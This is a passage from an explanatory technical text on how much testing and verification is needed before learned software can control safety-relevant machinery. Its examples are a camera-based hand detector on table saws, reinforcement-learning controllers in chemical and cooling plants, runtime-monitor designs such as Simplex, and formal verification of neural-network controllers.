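| Below 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3, performance level e | 30 million | 34 years | 300 years |

If one dangerous failure occurs during a test for SIL 2, the required time rises from 3 million to about 4.7 million hours.

BG BAU says that a trial with 50 saws over 15 months proved Hand Guard's effectiveness and reliability. It does not give the operating hours, but if each saw ran for 1,000 hours a year, the total would be 62,500 hours. Even with no failures, that many hours would rule out only failure rates above about 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, some 16 times the limit for level c. The trial could have revealed serious defects, but it was much too short to show that the hand detection meets level c.

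The calculation also assumes that somebody notices every failure. If the detector misses a hand that passes close to the blade without touching it, the failure may go unnoticed. A workshop that counts only injuries will therefore underestimate how often the detector fails.

### When the software or the workshop changes

The failure rate depends on the workshop as well as the software. Suppose a saw has a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, and the workshop then introduces a new glove for 5% of the work. If the rate with this glove is 10⁻⁴ per hour, the overall rate rises to about 6 × 10⁻⁶, even though the saw itself hasn't changed. Three million hours with the old gloves would not have revealed the higher rate with the new one.

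Retraining also weakens the earlier evidence, because it may change many of the model's internal values at once, and the new version could miss a hand that the old one detected. These effects are harder to trace than those of a one-line change to ordinary code, where a programmer can often find which functions are affected. Developers can test the new version on the old images, but this only covers cases they already have.

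Since August 2025, Altendorf has delivered its saws with a new generation of Hand Guard. The company says an "expanded AI database" reduces unintended stops. More data can reduce both unintended stops and missed hands. Developers can also reduce unintended stops by raising the threshold for detecting a hand, but the system will then miss more hands. In its announcement, Altendorf gives no figures for either error and does not mention a new type examination. Users can also switch the new generation off temporarily for certain applications, whereas BG BAU wrote in 2023 that nobody could switch the function off. Experience with the older saws is therefore only indirect evidence about the new ones.

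DGUV Test's principles for construction cameras allow testers to examine only what changed after a manufacturer modifies a product. This makes sense for a new mounting bracket, but it is unclear what would count as the change after retraining. The principles also require that users can identify the active software version, so that any failures can at least be attributed to the right version.

A manufacturer that retrained its software every year and wanted direct evidence for SIL 2 would need 3 million hours of use with each version. That would take 342 machines running without pause for a year, or 3,000 saws used for 1,000 hours each. European machinery law has special rules for safety functions that change their own behaviour, but changes made by the manufacturer create the same statistical problem.

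### Can other evidence shorten the test?

Most of the three million hours would be uneventful, so testers could save time by staging the dangerous moments. If a hand gets dangerously close to the blade once every 100 hours, a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour allows one miss in 10,000 approaches. By the same calculation as before, about 30,000 staged approaches without a miss would be enough. A machine could move artificial hands towards the blade that many times in a few weeks. This works only if the estimate of one approach per 100 hours is right and the staged approaches resemble real ones in all the ways that affect the software.

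Simulation can produce millions of examples of a hand approaching the blade, including some too dangerous to stage. Egawa and Mariani (2022), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, a presentation on a draft technical report about AI in safety functions, recommend simulation for carefully chosen stress tests, along with physical tests to check the simulation and uncover unforeseen problems. If the system misses a hand in a realistic simulation, that is a good reason to improve the software, but a run without misses is little evidence that it would detect a hand in a glove that the simulation's programmers never modelled.

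Engineers can also use what they knew before the test. In a Bayesian calculation, they start with a prior, their estimate of how likely each possible failure rate is, and update it with the test results. One convenient prior has the same effect as adding failure-free hours to the test, so a prior equivalent to two million hours leaves only one million to run. The engineers then have to justify those two million hours. They might use experience with an older version, but then they have to assume that this experience applies to the new one.

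The choice of prior can matter more than the test. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that the failure rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour and assign the other 10% to a rate of 10⁻⁴. After only 30,000 hours without a failure, the probability of the higher rate falls from 10% to about half a percent. But this prior excludes every rate in between. A system with a rate of 10⁻⁵, ten times the SIL 2 limit, would have a 74% chance of finishing the same test without a failure.

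Redundant sensors reduce the testing needed only if they fail in different situations. If each of two detectors misses one hand in 1,000 and the misses are independent, both miss the same hand only once in a million approaches. But if neither detector can recognise one hand in 10,000, both miss about 100 times as many. A second camera helps when the first one breaks, but the software may fail to recognise the same hands in both cameras' images. Egawa and Mariani therefore recommend diversity, including different development teams, training data, labelling rules and sensors. On a saw, an electrical sensor in the blade could back up the cameras because it does not depend on what a hand looks like. It would still be weakest with fast hands, so it would add little protection in the accidents where the cameras are most useful.

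The existing hood is a more promising reason to accept less testing. It serves the same purpose as the simple monitors that Fraunhofer IESE recommends. Schneider and colleagues add that the learned layers should be good enough that the simple monitor is rarely needed. Suppose a correctly adjusted hood stops nine out of ten hands that would otherwise touch the blade, and the cameras miss one hand in 100. If the two fail independently, one hand in 1,000 reaches the blade.

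The hood and the cameras may not fail independently. A tall piece of wood, for example, could force the operator to raise the hood and also hide a hand from the cameras. Operators who trust the cameras may also adjust the hood less carefully. But even if they always left it raised, one hand in 100 would reach the blade, compared with one in ten with the hood alone. The cameras would make the saw more dangerous only if they missed more than one hand in ten, or if operators became so careless that their hands approached the blade far more often.

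About 30 random approaches of a hand without a miss are enough to rule out a miss rate above one in ten. Showing that the cameras are a useful addition is therefore much easier than showing that they meet SIL 2. IFA was right to allow them on this basis.

Direct evidence would come from comparing injuries on saws with and without the cameras, but even the basic accident figures are inconsistent. IFA cites 177 accidents on such saws in trade and industry between 2014 and 2017, or about 44 a year. Altendorf, citing the accident insurers, gives an average of nine reportable accidents per working day, or more than 2,000 a year. The two figures must measure different things, so a fair comparison would need a single definition of an accident and the hours each group of saws was in use.

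## Reinforcement learning in control of chemical, gas and cooling plants

In some chemical plants and cooling systems, trained software chooses how to set valves, pumps and temperatures around the clock, and nobody wrote down what it should do in each situation. Hand Guard's software, by contrast, learned only to recognise hands, and engineers wrote the rules for what the saw does next.

### One control loop

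A distillation column is a tall vessel that separates a mixture by boiling it, often with heat from steam. Substances with a low boiling point rise as vapour, and the rest collects as liquid at the bottom. If the liquid level swings, the product may become less pure.

Plants usually use PID (proportional-integral-derivative) control for such jobs. Its formula sets a valve according to how far the level is from its target, how much error has built up and how fast the error is changing. Engineers choose the weight of each term. In reinforcement learning, software develops its own rule by trial and error.

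At each step, perhaps once a minute, the software receives an observation, such as the level and several temperatures. It responds with an action, such as a new steam valve position, and then receives a reward, a number that scores the result (for example, minus the tonnes of steam used). Training adjusts the policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to increase the total reward over time.

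The highest immediate reward can lead to a worse total. Suppose that leaving the steam valve alone costs 5 tonnes of steam in each of the next two hours. Partly closing it costs only 2 tonnes in the first hour, but the column cools and needs 12 in the second. The totals are −10 and −14, so the software should leave the valve alone. Researchers write the expected total after taking action a in situation s as Q(s, a). Many methods give later rewards less weight:

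Q(s, a) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the first reward, r₁ the next, and γ a number between 0 and 1.

Policy iteration, a common method, estimates Q from experience with the current policy, then changes the policy to choose the action with the highest Q in each situation. The new policy produces new experience, and the process repeats. The software may have to try bad actions to learn that they are bad, which can be dangerous in a column full of flammable gas.

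### Two valves in Yokkaichi

At the chemical company JSR's plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, a distillation column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Two valves affect the liquid level and the use of steam and waste heat. Rain and snow upset the process so much that automatic control failed, and experienced operators set the valves by hand.

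Yokogawa (2022), an announcement by the control-system maker, describes how it and JSR gave a trained policy control of the valves. They first built a simulator from the plant's design information and trained the policy in it. Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* reports about 30 learning trials. Engineers then compared the policy's choices with past and live data, and experienced operators judged its instructions. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, operators at this stage typed the proposed valve settings into the control system themselves.

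The policy controlled the valves directly for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The existing interlocks and emergency shutdown systems stayed in place, and staff could stop the policy at any time. During the run, several operators phoned a colleague to ask whether they should stop it, because it moved the valves in ways they had never considered. They found the policy unpredictable, but the companies report no harm from it.

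The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown and lasted almost a year in all. Yokogawa (2023) reports no problems, although the outdoor temperature varied by about 40°C, and says the plant then adopted the policy permanently. It also reports a 40% reduction in steam use compared with manual control, counting only the steam used to maintain the liquid level. The companies measured this reduction themselves by comparing the new operation with the old.

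Even a year of operation, which is a long test for a new controller, is limited evidence of safety. By the formula used for the saw, 840 hours without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about one every 280 hours. A full year without a failure would rule out only rates above about one every four months. The interlocks therefore still matter, however well the policy has worked so far.

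The policy appears to stay fixed until engineers replace it with a new version, as they do from time to time. The 2023 announcement says the same model could remain in use after the plant was modified during the shutdown. But the later account says a new, more stable version started in April 2022, after Yokogawa had revised the model using the plant's data. Both statements can be true if the old version would also have worked. In that case, the new version ran for most of the year, so the results provide little evidence of how well the original controlled the modified plant.

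The later account describes the policy as a routine part of operations. The policy keeps the level within 5% of the target, and the staff want to narrow this to about 2%. They are developing another version and can return to the current one if the new one fails.

In November 2026, Yokogawa began selling a version of its CENTUM control system that supports this kind of control, according to the company's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), a machine-written news summary, adds that the policy runs inside the plant's own controller and that operators monitor it much like a PID loop. Other plants can now install such policies more easily, but the product launch doesn't show how well they will work there.

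### Several agents at a Saudi gas plant

Yokogawa has also installed its software at Fadhili, a gas plant owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco. Part of the plant removes acidic gases from natural gas by absorbing them in a solution of amines. Steam then heats the solution to drive out the gases, so that the plant can reuse the solution.

Several trained policies, which the companies call agents, control this process together. *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (Gas Processing News, 2025) reports that the engineers trained the agents on a simulator and introduced them in three phases. According to *AI agency* (Engineer Live), the engineers tested the agents' responses to a wide range of simulated disturbances and left the plant's safety and interlock functions intact.

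The companies report 10–15% less amine and steam, about 5% less power, and far fewer manual interventions. These are their own initial results, published while a detailed evaluation was still under way. Neither article specifies the valves or targets that the agents adjust, the measurement period or the baseline, so the figures are hard to compare with those from Yokkaichi.

It is also unclear whether the agents change during operation. Engineer Live says they can "adapt" to situations outside their training, but this may only mean that a frozen policy still chooses sensible actions in those situations. That reading fits Yokogawa's definition of autonomous control, which requires the software to handle unfamiliar situations "to a certain extent".

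Several agents can also disturb each other, as warehouse robots do. If one agent uses more steam, another may soon have less heat available. Training the agents together in the simulator can prepare them for this if the simulator reproduces the effect of one agent's steam use on another's heat supply.

### Cooling data centres and buildings

In 2016, Google began using software to recommend cooling settings for its data centres, which operators then applied. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a later version that applies the settings itself. Every five minutes, neural networks use readings from thousands of sensors to predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. The software rules out combinations that breach its safety limits and selects the remaining one with the lowest predicted energy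 use, which the data centre's local controller checks again. Operators can switch back to conventional rules at any time.

Google reports that energy savings, measured against the period before the software took control, grew from 12% to about 30% over nine months. Gamble and Gao attribute the growth to more training data, although other changes in the data centres could have contributed. They also say that Google kept the software within a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for safety.

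*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count this system as confirmed reinforcement learning because it finds no public primary source that rules out predictive control, a different method. But the engineers who adapted the system for other buildings describe its core algorithm as reinforcement learning. The distinction matters little for safety, since either way the software chooses actions using a trained model that may be wrong.

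The adapted version, BCOOLER, is much better documented publicly. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes tests on a university campus and in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. BCOOLER controls chiller plants, which produce cold water for air conditioning. Every five minutes it uses 50 readings to choose 12 settings, including water temperatures and the number of pumps.

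BCOOLER learned from the plants' own data, without a simulator, and the developers retrained it every day. At each step, it generated about 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied 59 fixed constraints. For each combination, ten neural networks predicted the energy use over the next 15 minutes, along with measurements subject to 24 further limits, such as a maximum water temperature. BCOOLER discarded combinations that it predicted would break a limit and usually selected the remaining one with the lowest predicted energy use.

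In 5% of its decisions, BCOOLER tries a promising option with a less certain outcome. It makes 288 decisions a day, so it runs about 14 small experiments a day on a working plant. If no permitted option remains, or a measurement exceeds a limit by too much, the plant returns to its conventional rules. The developers and Trane, which provided the building management system, could also switch BCOOLER off by hand.

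To measure the savings, Luo and colleagues alternated daily between BCOOLER and the conventional rules for three months at each site. They ignored the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the other building.

This is stronger evidence than a year-to-year comparison because weather and demand affected both controllers about equally. However, the people who built BCOOLER and the rules also measured the results, and they corrected the software during the test. Because the policy was retrained daily and control alternated, the three months tested about 45 versions at each site rather than one fixed policy. The survey describes the evidence as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout.

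### A reward that leads to the wrong policy

For a given site, the software optimises whatever reward its designers choose, even if they have forgotten something or given it too little weight. Suppose the reward for the distillation column is minus the tonnes of steam used, with a penalty of 5 for every hour of impure product. The software finds two policies:

| | Careful policy | Thrifty policy |
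|---|---|---|
| Steam per day | 240 tonnes | 192 tonnes |
| Hours of impure product per day | 0 | 6 |
| Total reward with a penalty of 5 | −240 | −222 |
| Total reward with a penalty of 50 | −240 | −492 |

With a penalty of 5, training favours the thrifty policy, which spoils the product for a quarter of the day. The careful policy scores higher only if the penalty exceeds 8. The training algorithm works correctly in both cases, so testing it would not reveal that a penalty of 5 is too low. To find that mistake, someone has to compare the reward with what the plant needs.

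Takamitsu Matsubara, whose institute developed the Yokkaichi algorithm with Yokogawa, says reward design is the key to reinforcement learning. BCOOLER's reward contains only energy use, so without separate limits its best policy would be to turn the cooling off. Luo and colleagues chose separate limits rather than penalties because they found suitable penalties very hard to obtain.

The limits were also difficult to define. Building managers could easily tell whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they had never needed to list every condition in mathematical form. Some limits conflicted, which left BCOOLER with no permitted action. Others prohibited actions that were routine under the conventional rules. The developers had to work through these cases with Trane and relax some of the limits.

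### When the plant differs from the simulator

A policy can also fail in a plant because the simulator got some detail wrong. Suppose the liquid in a column is 4 centimetres too high, and the policy has learned to correct the whole error every minute. In the simulator, each correction takes effect within a minute. In the plant, a slow valve delays it by one more minute, so the policy orders a second correction before the first has had any effect:

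| Minute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the simulator (cm) | +4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Error in the plant (cm) | +4 | +4 | 0 | −4 | −4 | 0 | +4 |

The level in the plant keeps swinging, and another minute of delay would make the swings grow. More training in the same simulator would not help, because the policy already performs perfectly there. Engineers could produce a gentler policy by varying the delay during training, but they would first have to suspect that the delay might vary.

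Comparing the policy with past data reveals only some of its problems. If the policy would have opened a valve further than the operator did at two o'clock, the later records still show how the column reacted to the operator's setting. The comparison can therefore expose an absurd choice, but not what a reasonable-looking one would have caused. The stage at Yokkaichi in which operators entered the proposed settings by hand was valuable because it showed how the real column responded, while a person could still refuse a setting.

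Engineers can also train the simulator itself. A diagram in PTQ's *REFINING INDIA 2025* (2025) shows a version of Yokogawa's process that generates the simulator from two years of plant data. Such a simulator may reflect the current plant better than old design documents do, but the data contain little information about actions that nobody took in those years. The Yokkaichi staff say that a person cannot operate both valves at once, whereas the policy can. Records of manual operation might therefore contain few examples of the simultaneous movements that make the policy useful.

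### Conditions that the controller creates itself

In the joiner's workshop, gloves and sunlight changed the camera system's images. A controller can also cause a distribution shift through its own actions, because they affect what it observes next. If it learned from data that another controller produced, it may soon encounter conditions missing from that data.

BCOOLER's developers had this problem before the system took any unfamiliar actions, because the conventional rules almost always responded to the same situation in the same way. If the rules always run two pumps on hot days and one on cool days, for example, a neural network can predict energy use from the weather alone, and the data don't show how much of the difference comes from the second pump.

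The real networks predicted the old data well, but their predictions often did not change when the developers changed the settings, which made those networks useless for choosing settings. To detect this, Luo and colleagues wrote tests based on expert knowledge. For instance, running one chiller instead of two at low demand should reduce the predicted energy use. They also cut the number of readings from 176 to 50 and trained the networks only on data that BCOOLER had produced, even though they had about ten times as much from rule-based control.

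Searching for the best option increases the effect of prediction errors. Suppose all 100,000 combinations would really use 500 kilowatts, and the predictions have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 10. The lowest prediction would be around 456 kilowatts, and the software would select that combination for a saving that does not exist. Real errors are correlated, so the size of the effect would differ, but a search still tends to favour options whose power use the model underestimates.

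BCOOLER counters this by comparing its ten networks' predictions for each option. If they differ widely, it treats the option as worse than the average prediction suggests. This works when the predictions differ in unfamiliar conditions, but all ten networks learned from the same data, so they may make the same mistake.

Daily retraining helps BCOOLER adapt as equipment gets dirty and sensors drift. But as with the saw, each update makes earlier test results less reliable, which also matters for the legal duties that follow an update.

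### Why give a controller this freedom at all?

Fixed rules can also fall short, though they may seem safer after so many difficulties. In the 1950s, the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby gave a general reason for this. Suppose a plant encounters 12 kinds of disturbance, and each leads to a different result under any one valve setting. A controller with only three settings cannot reduce the number of different results below 12 / 3 = 4. To produce the same result every time, it needs at least 12 settings. Ashby called the principle that a varied environment requires a varied response the law of requisite variety.

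The column at Yokkaichi fits this description. The plant's staff had tried to automate the valves with PID control and with advanced process control, which uses a mathematical model to predict how the process will respond. Neither worked well enough, so operators supplied the missing variety, day and night. Training a policy therefore moved decision freedom from people to software and added little. A fair comparison between the policy and the operators has to include the operators' mistakes and fatigue.

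Luo and colleagues also argue that the best combination of settings for a chiller plant depends on the weather, the demand and the condition of the equipment, and that there are too many combinations for a person to write good rules for all of them. For example, the rules kept one water temperature constant, but BCOOLER often lowered it. This increased the cooling towers' power use but reduced the chillers' power use by more.

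Ashby's law is a good reason to allow a controller many responses, but it does not show that the controller will choose the right one, or require the responses to be learned. A conventional optimiser with a detailed physical model could have as many responses, and engineers could inspect the model. Luo and colleagues object mainly that such a model takes a lot of work to build and maintain for each building. They compared BCOOLER with rules, not with such an optimiser, so their results do not show whether BCOOLER or the optimiser is better.

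The argument also applies less to emergencies. Keeping a product pure may require a different valve position each time the weather changes, whereas cutting off the heat may be the right response to many different faults. A plant can therefore give a policy considerable freedom in normal operation and still limit it with a simple mechanism.

### A simple controller as a backup

The computer scientist Lui Sha developed this idea into a design called Simplex, which Crenshaw (2008), a thesis by one of his doctoral students, traces to a paper Sha published in 2001. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with two programs that sort a list, one slow but proven correct and the other fast but too complicated to verify. A small, verified program lets the fast one rearrange the list but not add or delete anything, and checks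 whether the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final list is correct whatever the fast program does.

Checking a command to a machine is harder, because it may be impossible to tell whether the command is the best one. Simplex instead lets the complex controller proceed only if the simple controller could still keep the system stable after the command. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller is new and sophisticated, while its secondary controller uses the well-understood control laws of the older 747. The aircraft should always fly within the range that the secondary controller can handle.

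Simplex combines a runtime monitor with a second controller that can keep the system running, whereas an interlock can only block or stop something. The plants at Yokkaichi and Fadhili rely on interlocks, while BCOOLER's return to the conventional rules resembles Simplex.

A bound can provide a strong guarantee. In the water tank example from the discussion of hybrid automata, the proof that the tank cannot overflow holds whatever the controller does before a reading reaches 90 centimetres, so a trained policy could operate the valve freely until then.

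### Is it enough to verify the bound?

Engineers have to identify everything a policy can influence before they can set a bound. Even the tank's guarantee depends on an assumption about the policy, because the tank might overflow if the policy could also speed up the pump. If every policy were as easy to contain as the one at the tank, engineers could leave it unverified and examine only the bound. Fraunhofer IESE comes close to this position in its case for simple monitors.

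The monitor also has to measure the right thing. *Increasingly-Autonomous CPS* (Hugues and Cancila, 2022) recounts how a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant received the command to close in 1979 but stayed open. The control panel showed the command instead of the valve's actual position, so the operators made wrong decisions. A monitor with the same information would also have registered the valve as closed, however carefully engineers had verified its logic.

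BCOOLER shows how a faulty sensor can lead a trained policy to break a limit. The water in the main pipe had to stay at or below 45°F (about 7°C). A chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the one in the main pipe, so BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which made the pipe's sensor read exactly 45°F. Luo and colleagues present this as a clever correction of a miscalibrated sensor, but this assumes that the pipe's sensor is right. If the chiller's sensor is right instead, the water is 2°F too warm, and a monitor that uses the pipe's sensor will not detect it.

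A monitor can measure correctly and still intervene too late. Luo and colleagues did not allow a chiller to turn on and off more than once every two hours, to avoid frequent switching. Suppose a policy turns one off just before a hot afternoon. If the monitor waits until the water is too warm, the backup rules may be unable to cool the building without breaking this limit. The monitor needs to intervene while the remaining chillers can still meet the demand, so it needs a demand forecast. A delay that causes some discomfort in an office could cause an explosion in a reactor that generates its own heat.

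Finally, the backup needs a safe state it can reach. BCOOLER can return to the rules that already ran the building, and Google's cooling software switches to what Gamble and Gao call a neutral state. At Yokkaichi, the staff say they can simply stop the policy and go back to normal operation. But normal operation used to depend on experienced operators who set the two valves by hand. The plant's managers say such operators are retiring, and those who remain get less practice while the policy controls the valves. This backup may therefore be weaker in ten years, even if nobody changes the software.

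Some machines have no single safe state. In *Establishing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Management in 'Intelligent' Aero-Engine Control*, Kurd, Kelly and colleagues limit the temperature of an engine's turbine blades to 813°C in normal flight and 1,730°C when the aircraft needs maximum thrust to avoid a collision. A monitor that enforced the normal limit in that emergency could contribute to the crash. They propose software that adjusts the limits during flight, but warn that imposing a new limit may itself cause a sudden jump in the engine controls. This software is also another complicated system that engineers have to verify.

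Even with a good bound, a plant is safer under a good policy. The relief valve described earlier fails about once in 150 demands. If the process reaches the pressure limit once a year, the vessel will burst about once in 150 years. If a poor policy pushes the pressure to the limit every week, the vessel will burst about once every three years, even though the valve is just as reliable.

Engineers therefore also need some evidence about the policy, at least about how often it will rely on the bound. A year of operation can provide much of that evidence for the column at Yokkaichi, because frequent shutdowns would have been obvious. It provides less evidence about rare combinations of weather and faults, for which engineers would need a much longer record or a mathematical proof about the policy.

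## What can be proved about a neural-network controller

A proof about a trained policy has to cover the policy and the plant together, because a valve setting that is harmless at one liquid level may be dangerous at another. Researchers who write software for such proofs compare their tools every year at ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition with a category for neural networks that control physical systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, which involved four tools and 12 benchmark problems.

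### The task

Each problem has four parts: equations for the physical system, a trained network that no longer changes, a set of possible starting states, and a requirement. The simplest kind of requirement is that the system never enters a forbidden region during a fixed period. The tool has to prove this for every possible starting state.

In one problem, a network controls a car's acceleration while another car drives 79 to 100 metres ahead. Both travel at 30 to 32 metres per second when the car in front suddenly slows down. The forbidden region covers every state where the gap is smaller than 10 metres plus the distance the rear car travels in 1.4 seconds, a total of about 52 metres at its initial speed. The network makes a decision every 0.1 seconds, so a proof for five seconds covers 50 decisions.

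*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes verifying a neural network in a control loop from verifying a network alone, which has its own competition, VNN-COMP. For a network alone, a tool might prove that no small change to the input changes the output. In a control loop, each output also affects the next state the network receives, so the tool has to track outputs and states over many steps.

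A tool can report a proof, a counterexample or "unknown". The last means only that the tool could not settle the question.

### What the tools proved

The four tools are CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. The table shows six of the cases they worked on:

| Problem | State variables | Neurons | Period | Tools that found a proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps its distance | 6 | 100 | 5 s | immrax (0.1 s), JuliaReach (0.5 s), CROWN-Reach (2.9 s), CORA (3.2 s) |
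| Simple car model reaches a target | 4 | 500 | 10 s | JuliaReach (7 s), CORA (8 s), CROWN-Reach (11 s) |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 128 | 6 s | CROWN-Reach (135 s), CORA (412 s) |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, robust training | 4 | 128 | 6 s | CORA (2 s), JuliaReach (8 s), CROWN-Reach (22 s), immrax (33 s) |
| Quadrotor reaches and holds a height | 12 | 192 | 5 s | CORA (33 s), CROWN-Reach (58 min) |
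| Spacecraft approaches another | 4 | 512 | 40 s | None |

Some proofs cover much less than the original problem. CORA could prove that a cart balances a pole only after its developers shrank each of the four starting ranges to 40% of its length, which leaves about 2.6% (0.4⁴) of the original set. JuliaReach could handle the quadrotor only with each of six starting ranges cut to a hundredth of its length, which leaves a trillionth of the original set.

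Counterexamples are often quicker to find. In a problem with a simple aeroplane model, three tools each took no more than seven seconds to find a flight that broke the limits. That model has 12 state variables, as many as the quadrotor.

None of the 12 problems represents an industrial plant. The robot comes closest because it resembles a workshop cart, but it has to avoid only one stationary obstacle whose position is known exactly. Sasaki and colleagues call the networks "fairly simple". Each has at most a thousand neurons and 12 inputs, and controls at most six quantities in the physical system, whereas BCOOLER, the cooling controller described earlier, used 50 readings to choose 12 settings.

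The short periods are less of a difference than they seem, because the number of decisions matters as well as the time. A controller that acts once a minute makes only 50 decisions in 50 minutes. But a proof covering 50 minutes of operation would still cover little for a distillation column that runs day and night.

### A network for CERN's cooling towers

CERN has examined a small neural network for controlling the cooling towers that supply cold water to the Large Hadron Collider. The controller has to choose each tower's operating mode and fan speed to keep the water within strict temperature limits with as little energy as possible. Calculating the best choice from a physical model takes more memory and computing power than a PLC has, so engineers trained the network to imitate that calculation. The preliminary version has four layers of eight neurons.

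*Verification of neural networks meets PLC code* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, 2023) checked this network in the form a PLC would run. One requirement was that the fan run at 60% to 100% of full speed whenever the tower is in ventilation mode. PLCverif took 41 minutes to find a violation, and Z3, a general-purpose solver, took 17. The engineers reproduced the violation in a PLC simulator. A specialised network verifier checked several other properties in less than a second, but it could not check this one because it accepts only one output at a time.

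Plain testing worked better than any of these tools. The network has three temperature inputs, which the engineers rounded to a tenth of a degree and limited to expected ranges. This left 273,921 combinations, and a computer tried them all in 288 seconds. But adding a fourth sensor with 100 possible values would increase the time to eight hours, and adding a fifth like it would increase the time to 33 days.

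These checks cover the network's outputs, not the resulting water temperature. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues leave proofs about the whole control loop to future work. CERN had not put the network into operation when Fink and Fernández Adiego presented the project in *Functional Safety, Formal methods and Neural Networks at BE-ICS* (2023).

### How a tool calculates a reachable set

A simulation follows one starting state. To cover all of them, a tool follows a whole set of states:

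1. It takes the set of states in which the system may be when the network makes a decision.
2. It calculates a range that includes every output the network could give for those states.
3. It uses the physical equations to calculate where these outputs could take the system before the next decision.
4. It encloses the result in a simple shape, such as a box, and checks whether the shape touches the forbidden region.
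5. It repeats the procedure with the new shape.

The shape may include states that the system cannot reach. The next round treats them as possible, so the excess can build up.

One cause of excess is losing track of how quantities depend on each other. Many networks use neurons called rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and a network calculates

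y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x)

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is always 0, but interval arithmetic can return a wider range because it stores only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. When ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, it calculates a lowest difference of 0 − 1 = −1 and a highest of 1 − 0 = 1, so it returns [−1, 1]. These bounds include cases where one ReLU(x) is 0 and the other is 1, which is impossible because both depend on the same x. A tool that tracks this dependence can represent both terms as r and calculate r − r = 0.

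In a control loop, the same mistake can ruin a proof. Suppose the liquid level in a column is at most 1 centimetre too high or too low. Once a minute, a network with two neurons changes the level by

u = 0.5 ReLU(−x) − 0.5 ReLU(x)

This equals −0.5x, so the error halves every minute. Interval arithmetic gives a change between −0.5 and 0.5. Adding this to an error between −1 and 1 gives [−1.5, 1.5], which includes the impossible case in which the level is too high and the network raises it further.

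More precise tools replace each ReLU with a straight line plus a bounded error. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) equals 0.5x + e₁, where e₁ is between 0 and 0.5, and ReLU(−x) equals −0.5x + e₂ with the same limits on e₂. The new level is then 0.5x + 0.5(e₂ − e₁), which lies between −0.75 and 0.75. If the tool does this every minute, the largest possible error in centimetres develops as follows:

| Minute | True value | Straight lines | Interval arithmetic |
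|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 58 |

Interval arithmetic can prove that the level stays within 2 centimetres of its target only for the first two minutes. The straight-line bounds can still prove it after that, even though they overestimate the error by a factor of 58 after ten minutes.

The straight lines would fail if the column were less stable. Suppose the error grew by 60% a minute without control, and the network subtracted 1.1 times the error. The true error would still halve every minute, but the estimate from the straight lines would grow by 5%. Similarly, CORA's developers found that the spacecraft's simulated flights looked stable while the calculated set "explodes over time".

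### Two cases for every undecided neuron

A tool can remove the excess in the column example by splitting the starting set at zero. In the half where x is positive, ReLU(x) equals x and ReLU(−x) equals 0, so both error terms disappear and the tool gets the exact answer. The same happens in the half where x is negative.

Two cases are enough here because the sign of x determines the sign of both neurons. In a larger network, each neuron receives a different weighted sum of the inputs. If the starting set allows both signs for a neuron, that neuron is undecided, and the tool may have to consider each sign separately. The network is linear in each case, so standard methods can solve each one quickly, but n undecided neurons can produce 2ⁿ cases. Ten undecided neurons can require 1,024 cases, and 300 can require about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

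*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network, but no known method of verification is quick in every case, as with finding the best paths for warehouse robots. One reason is that neurons can compute logical operations. If a and b are each 0 or 1, ReLU(a + b − 1) equals 1 only when both are 1, which is the logical "and". A network can therefore encode a logical puzzle of any size, so a method that quickly verified every network could also quickly solve every such puzzle.

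Trained networks are often easier to verify than such puzzles. Katz and colleagues proved properties of 45 prototype aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 ReLUs. One property was that the network always outputs "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away. Their method splits a neuron into two cases only when necessary, and it could ignore many neurons altogether.

A control loop makes the problem harder because the cases multiply with every decision. Ten undecided neurons at each of 50 decisions could produce 2⁵⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰, cases. Tools therefore accept some excess and usually split only the starting set. CROWN-Reach divided the quadrotor's starting set into 1,024 pieces by splitting three of its six uncertain variables eight ways and a fourth in two. Splitting all six eight ways would have produced 262,144 pieces.

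### Has computing cost become less of a problem?

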